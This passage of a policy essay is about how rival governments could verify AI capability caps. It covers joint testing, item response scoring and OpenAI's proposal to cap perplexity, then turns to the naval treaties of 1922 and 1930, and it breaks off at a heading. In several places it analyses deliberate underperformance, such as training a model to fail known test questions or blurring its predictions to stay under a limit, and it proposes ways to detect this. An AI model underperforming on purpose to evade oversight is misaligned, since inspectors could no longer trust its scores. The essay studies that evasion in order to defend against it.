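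Two institutes could follow all this advice and still get different scores, since each would choose its own prompts, reasoning effort and number of attempts. The document also covers only tests that a computer grades. It leaves out agents, expert assessment and studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, although these are the tests most relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will work on agents next.

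### One tester, several developers

Differences in how laboratories test matter less if one laboratory tests everyone's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The tests mainly examined behaviour, such as whether models resisted attempts to bypass safeguards, flattered users or made up facts. Each company chose its own tests, so the exercise did not produce a common scale of ability.

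Governments can test models from more companies. In 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British shared the result with their American counterparts, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

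CAISI has also tested several Chinese models by itself. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with two-month-old models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included private ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The two sets of tests also covered different skills. V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44% against Opus's 60% on a private programming test and 32% against 46% on hacking.

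Two institutes can reach similar conclusions with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model roughly matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found both models comparable with closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The agreement is encouraging, although the two institutes are close partners and probably work in similar ways.

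Political decisions can cut off even a close partner's access to unreleased models. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI such models, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, as reported in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. A Chinese institute would be in a much weaker position. American testers can download most leading Chinese models, but the leading American models are closed, and outsiders normally get only the public versions with all their safeguards on.

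### Putting different batteries on one scale

If two countries insist on their own tests, statisticians may still be able to link the scores. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI uses a version of it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. CAISI uses a simpler version that works with individual tasks.

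CAISI begins with a grid that records which models solved which tasks. It assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid, giving equal weight to each subject. Finally, CAISI converts the abilities into points, so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% means odds of 4.)

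The Epoch index uses each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task. It gives each benchmark a slope, α, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the index can account for how well each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

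Suppose the United States tests Model A on its own battery and China tests Model B on another. Both countries also test an older open model, which serves as a reference. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the tasks within a battery are equally hard:

| Model | American battery | Chinese battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (odds of 4) | Not tested |
| B | Not tested | 60% (odds of 1.5) |
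| Reference | 50% (odds of 1) | 20% (odds of 0.25) |

Model A scored higher than Model B, but B took a harder test. A's odds of solving a task are 4 times the reference model's on the American battery, and B's are 6 times the reference model's on the Chinese one. The difficulty of each battery cancels out because the reference model took both. B therefore has 1.5 times A's odds, which puts it about 70 points ahead on the Elo scale.

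If each battery has 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on B's 70-point lead is about 155 points either way, so A could easily be the better model. The margin would be about 97 points if A and B had both taken the Chinese battery, because the comparison would not include the random error in the reference model's two scores. The two countries would need about 500 tasks in each battery before a lead that size was clearly more than chance.

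Without the reference model, nobody could compare A and B. Adding 100 points to A's ability and 100 points to the difficulty of every American task would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the data could not show which set of estimates was right. When models share only a few tests, the comparison is possible but depends heavily on those results. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and that estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

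Errors in the reference model's scores affect every comparison that depends on it. Suppose it scored 20% on the Chinese battery only because some questions were in its training data, and would otherwise have scored 10%. B's real lead over A would then be 211 points instead of 70. An open model whose training ended before either battery existed would be the safest reference, because every country could run identical weights and the questions could not have leaked into its training.

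The published margins of error also don't account for the choice of tests. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, each with a margin of about 28 points. DeepSeek's own choice of tests put the two models roughly level, removing a gap about seven times as large as either margin. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's scale showed American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, while an index from Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. The article also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

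One problem with a single score is that it treats different abilities as one. DeepSeek V4's strength in mathematics and weakness in hacking go into the same score, so someone has to decide how much each counts. Rivals could agree on the weights before testing, or use separate scales for dangerous skills such as hacking. But each separate scale would rest on fewer tasks and have a wider margin of error.

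### Trusting a rival's score

Suppose China announces that its newest closed model scored 900 on an agreed scale with a cap of 1,000. American officials would want to know whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the testers ran the test as they described, and whether the developer had seen the questions. A developer that had seen them could train the model to fail them and so lower its score to stay under the cap.

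Open weights make the first problem much easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It used a compressed version, with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. The Network also recommends this kind of check, but it works because developers currently want high scores. If a developer published a score that was too low, a tester who made the model underperform by mistake might match that score and conclude that the setup was correct.

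Before testing a closed model, the developer could compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes. Inspectors could later hash the model that serves customers and check whether the two match. Harmless changes, such as compressing the model to 8 bits, would also change the hash, so the developer would have to declare each version it uses. A match would still not show that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere.

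Inspectors could check the testing by rerunning a random sample of tasks, much as they could rerun part of a training run. If a tester had faked 10% of the results, a sample of 30 tasks would include at least one fake about 96% of the time. Recognising the fake would be harder, because models often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the Network warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero. Inspectors would therefore have to run each sampled task several times and compare success rates.

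Joint testing is difficult because the developer does not want to hand over its weights and the tester does not want to hand over its questions. Researchers have proposed running tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents encrypted and can sign a statement of which program it ran. Both sides would inspect the program beforehand, then the developer would load its weights and the tester its questions, and only the score would come out. But both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so China might refuse to rely on them. A government with physical access to a chip might also be able to tamper with it.

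A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced particular answers, without relying on the chip or revealing anything else about the model. Producing one takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is poorly suited to long tasks on the largest models.

Rivals could reduce the risk of leaks with simpler methods. Each country could write half the questions, give the other a hash of them before the test to prove it didn't change them later, and retire them after use. Testers could make scores on the old and new questions comparable by running the same reference model on both sets. If a model did much worse on its own country's questions than on the rival's, inspectors would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained it to fail them. These methods would be hardest to arrange for biological weapons, because the questions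 are dangerous to share and each country might have to accept a score on questions it had never seen.

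## Could perplexity serve as a common measure?

Perplexity would avoid many of the difficulties of joint testing. A tester runs the model over a fixed text and records how much probability it gave to each token that came next. The test needs no prompts, tools or graders, so two institutes with the same text and model should get almost the same number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared limits.

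### What OpenAI has proposed

Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", and developers could exceed a limit only after reaching a milestone in monitoring AI. His one example, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He would start with one limit and eventually add others, each with its own condition.

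Pachocki thinks there is little time. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects that AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. AI will probably speed up work on monitoring too, but he doubts the speedup will be enough to keep pace.

OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It also wants limits on how far AI surpasses people, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

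Lower perplexity scores are better, so the limit would be a minimum, such as a ban on building any model that scores below 0.70. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki gave no date for it either, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the follow-up still does not specify a verifier or a penalty.

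### How to calculate the score

Developers usually report log-perplexity, which they also call cross-entropy loss. For a test text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Perplexity is e^L.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, so L is their average, 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. The third token contributes about three-quarters of the total. One very low probability can therefore raise a model's perplexity a lot, even if most of its other predictions are good.

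The score also measures how well the model could compress the text. A program can use the model's predictions to store likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in more, at an average of L / ln 2 bits per token. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. To compress text well, a model has to learn the regularities that make the text predictable, from spelling to the logic of a computer program.

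### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI published its scores for models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The third column of the table below gives the geometric average probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
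| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot predict |

OpenAI measured these scores on code from its internal codebase. Code is more repetitive than most prose, so the same models would probably get much higher scores on novels or newspapers. A limit of 0.70 would therefore have no definite meaning until the parties specified the text.

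The changes are also small. The score fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems, and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would be a further fall of 8%. A common measure would have to be accurate to within a few percent to place a limit between those two scores.

OpenAI matched abilities to scores only after building the models. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi accepts his account of the mathematics results but doubts that the lower score necessarily caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Setting a limit of 0.70 today would mean extrapolating from a handful of models at one company.

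### Why two companies' scores differ

A company's tokenizer affects its score because L is an average per token. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. Suppose Model A scores 0.80 with a tokenizer that cuts the test text into pieces of 4.0 bytes on average, and Model B scores 0.76 with pieces of 3.6 bytes. (A byte is eight bits, enough to store one English letter.) On 36,000 bytes of text, the results are:

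| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Tokens in the text | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Total loss over the text | 7,200 | 7,600 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.305 |

Model B has the lower score per token, but it is the worse predictor, because it needs about 6% more bits to store the same text. The last row corrects for this by dividing by the length of the tokens:

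bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

For Model A, this is 0.80 ÷ (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.289. Every tokenizer divides up the same bytes, so the result no longer depends on where it splits the text. The correction is large compared with the differences that matter for a limit. Two equally good models whose tokens differ in length by 10% could have raw scores of 0.80 and 0.88, a gap as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

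Even OpenAI's series may have this problem, since the company switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the published figures are not corrected for the change. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, which usually makes tokens longer and raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, its later models are probably somewhat better predictors than they appear on the graph.

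Converting to bits per byte doesn't make scores comparable if companies use different test texts. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers commonly report a single perplexity for held-out text that mixes many kinds of language. Its benchmark instead measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of English and code. Two companies' models could get the same overall score even if one predicted legal documents much better and the other chemistry papers.

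Even when the test text is the same, a company that trains on more code will do better on a test made of code, whether or not its model is better in general. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, raised this objection to OpenAI's graph. Recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so part of their improvement may reflect the choice of test. Pachocki lists different test sets and training mixes among the metric's weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*, but thinks developers can find ways to compare their base models if they agree to be transparent.

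Microsoft has already made one comparison by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi quotes Suleyman as saying the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and expects companies to need bits per byte and new test sets in future.

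His comparison shows that two companies can measure their models on the same scale when they use the same text. It is weaker evidence about competitors in general, because Microsoft and OpenAI have been close partners for years. Outsiders also cannot repeat the measurement without OpenAI's private code.

### How much would a cap slow progress?

A major advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that governments would not have to adjust the limit whenever pretraining algorithms improved, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute for this reason.

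But perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, though GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger. A perplexity cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to stop that progress.

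Pretraining began to matter more again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's loss curve fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automation. A cap would therefore restrict OpenAI much more now than it would have in 2024, but developers could put more effort into post-training in response.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, tried to estimate how much room that would leave. He took every reasoning model for which he could find both a public base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

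Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all published after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The number c is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that progress would have continued without any improvement in perplexity (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

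If this also holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that now take a year would take about 23 months, with an uncertainty range of 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov says this doesn't make the cap a bad idea, since halving the pace is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in index scores. But 19 models are a small sample, and the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including larger budgets for reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models, especially under a cap that leaves only post-training and extra compute at the time of use as ways to improve. Developers would then move money and researchers into both, which could push progress well above half its old speed. But a fixed base model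 might have only so much ability to draw out, in which case progress would slow further. Nobody has yet tried to improve a frontier model under such a cap.

Ivanov's data help answer Ord's objection. His main result hardly changed when he switched between code, web text and miscellaneous writing, which suggests that a test on code is not badly misleading. He found weaker agreement among the individual datasets within each mix, so a treaty's test would work better if it averaged results over many texts instead of relying on one.

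### Keeping the score high on purpose

As with capability tests, a cap would reward developers for scoring badly, which could be easy. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that letter zero probability.

A subtler method would be to blur the model's predictions. Suppose a developer reduces every probability by 5% and spreads the remainder evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss rises by up to 0.05, so a model that scores 0.76 could score about 0.81 and comply with a rule against losses below 0.80. The model's first choice for each token would stay the same, and the developer could remove the blur after the inspection.

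An inspector with the model's weights could catch blurring applied outside the network fairly easily, but a weakness that the developer had trained into the weights would be harder to spot. One defence would be to continue pretraining briefly on fresh text. An unweakened model should improve only slightly, while one that had learned to predict badly would probably improve much faster. No developer has published a test of this method on a large, deliberately weakened model.

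Developers could also achieve the same result without cheating. They could stop pretraining at the limit and teach the model the rest in post-training, or train mainly on synthetic exercises that make the model good at useful tasks but poor at predicting ordinary documents. Pachocki concedes that new algorithms can make the stages of training harder to tell apart. The parties would need a rule for where pretraining ends, much as a compute cap needs a rule for what counts as part of a training run.

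### Nobody knows the lowest possible score

Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Even a perfect model would therefore have a loss above zero, and nobody knows how far above. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction will represent a larger leap in intelligence.

This makes it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. Suppose a company lowers its model's loss from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.60, the company has removed half of the avoidable loss, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.66, it has removed four-fifths, from 0.10 to 0.02. The same pair of limits would allow a moderate step in the first case and perhaps an enormous one in the second. Negotiators could place the limits closer together as losses fall, but they would be guessing at the right distance.

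### The cost of publishing, and who has followed

Pretraining scores show competitors how good a company's research is. OpenAI acknowledged this drawback and decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argued that Anthropic's figures could hardly be too sensitive to release if OpenAI had released its own.

Diario TI reported that Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, although he would rather have limits set by law than by an agreement between companies. thezvi expected Anthropic to publish nothing until at least 14 December, because American securities rules restrict what a company can say just after it lists its shares.

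Anthropic published earlier than that, on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's pretraining loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to make up for. His main concern is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

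The two largest American base-model developers that have published loss curves now agree that loss is worth tracking, but only OpenAI has proposed making it the main basis of a limit. Readers can use the two curves to rank the companies only if both companies report loss in the same unit and test on the same text.

METR's staff were mostly encouraging. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Google's position is less clear. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned, according to PYMNTS, that a low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. A model can indeed predict a common falsehood well, but that matters little for a limit meant to restrain capability. Press coverage up to early December mentioned no Google loss curve and no commitment from a Chinese developer.

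### What it would take between states

Rival governments would first need a test text that neither side's developers had seen. OpenAI's code would not work, because the Chinese government could not examine it and OpenAI would not want to hand it over. As with test questions, each country could supply half, using text written after the models' training ended. They would also have to agree on the text's encoding, because common Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, the international standard, but two in China's national standard. The same model's bits-per-byte score on the same Chinese text would therefore be 50% higher under the Chinese encoding.

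They would then have to agree how much each language and subject counts. Suppose the rule forbids any model below 0.33 bits per byte, and that each country's model is better in its own language:

| | English text | Chinese text | Average, 80% English | Average, 50% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.304 | 0.340 |
| Chinese model | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.332 | 0.320 |

If the test text is 80% English, the American model breaks the rule and the Chinese one complies. If it is half English and half Chinese, the result is reversed, even though neither country has measured anything wrongly. They could avoid this dispute by applying the limit to each language separately, so that a model breaks the rule if its perplexity falls below the limit in either.

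Inspectors would also need the base model, because post-training changes a model's predictions. Base models are sometimes easy to get for open models. Ivanov could test his 19 models without asking anyone because their developers had published the base versions. The need for base models would again favour American officials, since the leading American models are closed.

The developer of a closed model could show inspectors an old base model and claim that the product came from it. Comparing hashes of the two models' weights could not confirm or refute this, because post-training changes the weights. The inspectors would have to rerun a random stretch of the post-training to confirm that it turned the base model into the product.

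The test would be easy to run in secret. Scoring a million tokens with a model that uses a trillion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about half an hour on an H100 at peak speed. A secure enclave could run the model on the hidden text and report only whether the score was above or below the limit. Neither side would learn how close the other was to the limit, which would remove much of the commercial and military disadvantage of taking part, provided both trusted the chip.

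A limit on loss would also give some warning, because developers can measure loss throughout pretraining. The parties could require a notification at 0.74, say, and a halt at 0.70, and inspectors could test saved copies of the model during training. But inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs the same way they would under a compute cap.

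## How did the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 compare unlike fleets?

Rival governments had a similar argument about units and weights a century ago. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships, and *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1995) names the cost as a principal reason they began to talk. They met in Washington with France and Italy in November 1921, and less than three months later all five signed a treaty that limited their fleets by tonnage. They then tried to extend the limits to smaller warships, and from 1927 to 1930 the United States and Britain argued about how much one kind of cruiser was worth compared with another.

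### A unit made at the conference

In the summer of 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, asked the navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, for a "yardstick" for setting naval limits. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the Board took capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power. It proposed a million tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes kept that 5:5:3 ratio but roughly halved the totals by proposing that everyone stop building immediately.

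The 1922 treaty, printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

A warship's tonnage is its displacement, the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. This changes by thousands of tons as the ship burns fuel, so the negotiators needed a counting rule. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for war, including its crew, guns, ammunition and food, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water supplies the boilers.)

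Leaving fuel out of a ship's tonnage helped navies that had to cross oceans. Suppose two countries may each build a 10,000-ton cruiser. One needs 2,500 tons of fuel for the Pacific, and the other needs 1,000 for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, the first would have 7,500 tons left for hull, engines, armour and guns, and the second 9,000. If it didn't, both would have 10,000, although the long-range ship would still need a bigger hull to hold its fuel. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) calls the treaties' definition of tonnage a useful compromise and points out that no ship was ever in the condition it describes.

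The definition applied only to ships finished after the treaty. Existing ships kept the tonnage they had under each country's "national system of measurement", so the powers agreed on a ratio using figures they had calculated in different ways. In 1927 the British revealed that they had rated their battleships in "legend" tons, a national measure that gave lower figures. By the treaty's definition, their capital ships came to about 604,000 tons, against 580,450 on the treaty's list. As Braisted notes, this made the real ratio closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3.

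The treaty remained in force after the discovery that the British figures were a few per cent too low. This counts against the claim that rivals cannot accept a limit until they measure the same thing in the same way, since the United States, Britain and Japan had all agreed to scrap ships based on these figures. But the error was small and everyone could count battleships, so this is weak evidence that governments would accept a large discrepancy.

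### Which ships counted as existing strength

Under Hughes's plan, a navy could keep many of its finished ships but would have to scrap unfinished ones. The Americans put the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* on the scrapping list as unfinished. Japan objected that *Mutsu* had entered service on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened, and refused to give it up.

The negotiators settled this by letting the other two navies have new ships as well. Japan kept *Mutsu*. The United States could finish two more battleships and would then scrap two older ones, while Britain could build two new ones and would then scrap four. The treaty lists the resulting tonnages:

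| | Capital ships kept at first | After the exchanges | Cap on replacement ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

After the exchanges, the tonnage ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was 5 to 5.3 to 2.9. The fleets would reach 5:5:3 only as the three countries replaced old ships, and apart from Britain's two new battleships, they could not start replacements until November 1931. To get Japan to accept the lower number, the United States also promised not to strengthen its bases in the western Pacific. That promise affected how well an American fleet could fight near Japan, but the tonnage figures did not reflect it.

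### Building up to the limit

Two ships of equal tonnage could differ greatly in fighting power. The United States wanted to increase the elevation of the guns on some of its battleships so that they could fire farther, which led to a bitter dispute with Britain. The US Navy's General Board complained that equal tonnage would not mean equal sea power, because Britain had bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers.

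Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships and often protect or attack trade, caused the most trouble. The 1922 treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies then competed in cruisers, building them right up to these limits. The American magazine Time reported during the 1927 talks that this had produced a new type of "super-cruiser". By then Britain was building thirteen of them, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress had authorised.

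Some countries also lied about tonnage. The 1922 treaty required signatories to declare the displacement and main dimensions of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, and the 1930 treaty extended this to cruisers, but neither gave anyone a right to inspect. False declarations were harder to expose because the definition of tonnage counted armour but not fuel. A cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide sinks about an inch deeper for every 60 tons it takes on, so 1,000 tons of undeclared armour would lower it by about 17 inches. A foreign officer who saw the ship in harbour could not tell whether the extra weight was armour or fuel.

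Naval Gazing describes "extensive cheating" and identifies Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violators. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons each, far below their real weight. Every party had accepted the metric, and it made new ships comparable, but rivals could not check the declared tonnages.

### The failure at Geneva in 1927

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans wanted parity with Britain, and British officials had assured them beforehand that they accepted it, but the two navies wanted different ships. The United States had few overseas bases, so its admirals wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns. Britain had to patrol trade routes around the world, so it wanted many cruisers, most of them smaller and with 6-inch guns.

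The Americans proposed limiting each country's cruisers to a single total of between 250,000 and 300,000 tons. The British wanted two classes, with a strict limit on ships with 8-inch guns, and said they needed 70 to 75 cruisers, or about 600,000 tons. At that average of at least 8,000 tons per ship, 300,000 tons would have allowed Britain at most 37 cruisers. The Americans went up to 400,000 tons, but the British would not come down that far, and the conference ended on 4 August without an agreement.

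Britain and the United States both counted in tons, but a shared unit was not enough to settle their disagreement. Under a single total, the United States could have put its whole allowance into ships that outgunned most of Britain's, while the British plan would have required it to build many small cruisers it did not want.

In 1928 Britain and France proposed to limit heavy cruisers and leave cruisers with guns under seven inches unrestricted. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's leading authority on arms limitation, objected that "we must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open." Washington rejected the proposal, and in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers.

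### The search for a yardstick

That same month Jones suggested a formula for valuing a cruiser with 6-inch guns against a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. In April the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed a "yardstick" of this kind to a League of Nations commission that was trying to compare whole armed forces. Each ship would count for more or less than its actual tonnage depending on its guns, its age and perhaps other features. Delegates welcomed the idea, but according to Time the commission adjourned without debating the formula, and neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

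Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister that June, agreed in a letter of 8 July that a yardstick should measure parity. He asked Washington to send a naval officer to work it out with a British officer. Dawes (1929) forwarded the letter to Henry Stimson, the new American secretary of state, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*.

Stimson thought this might cause conflict between the two navies' experts. His reply, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), proposed that the governments first agree on displacement, guns and age as the formula's elements. He did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety". A week later, in another letter that Dawes passed on, MacDonald wrote that "we now only need the yardstick to make our agreement complete".

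By late July a U.S. State Department telegram listed the yardstick among the points already agreed, but the governments had agreed only that there should be one. They still had to decide how much to discount a ship for its age and for smaller guns, and the formula could not produce a result without those two numbers. According to Papers Past's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*, Dawes said he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on them.

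The Americans disagreed among themselves. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, because crews could fire it faster and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. In late 1928 another admiral, Andrew Long, had told Congress that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance against one with 8-inch guns. Jones thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board said 50%. The Board considered the whole formula subjective and preferred plain tonnage.

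Fanning notes that neither navy had battle experience with either type of cruiser, so nobody could test these values. The experts also had different 6-inch guns in mind. The General Board compared the 8-inch gun with an existing model, while Admiral William Pratt, the chief naval adviser to the American delegation in 1930, compared it with a new design that fired faster.

Each side favoured values that rated the other's ships highly, which supported its demands in a negotiation over equality. MacDonald thought one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones, which was a reason for the United States to build fewer large ones. Jones's 0.96 made Britain's many small cruisers look almost as strong, ton for ton, as America's large ones, which was a reason for Britain to have fewer tons. The Americans applied their yardsticks to British offers throughout the summer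 but never told the British what values they were using.

The negotiators never agreed on a formula. In early February 1930, two weeks after a new conference opened in London, leading American and British delegates met privately and concluded that a yardstick was impossible, according to Fanning. The next day Stimson spoke of its "futility". Jones replied that he had meant the yardstick only for specific building programmes at a particular time. Stimson later recalled that Jones had once dismissed it as camouflage.

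The idea still helped politically, and Braisted credits it with bringing Britain and the United States back to negotiations and eventually to agreement. It let them say they were seeking equality while they discussed fleets of different sizes. By September 1929 Britain had come down to 339,000 tons of cruisers and the United States was asking for 315,000, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Naval Armament*. A U.S. State Department telegram described the remaining gap as a question of whether three American cruisers should carry 8-inch guns. In November Dawes put the difference at 30,000 tons out of 2.4 million, the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929) reported.

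The change of government in Britain probably mattered more than the yardstick. In an August letter that Dawes sent to Washington, Gibson wrote that MacDonald ruled out war between Britain and the United States and so saw no need to balance their fleets exactly.

### Separate totals in the London treaty

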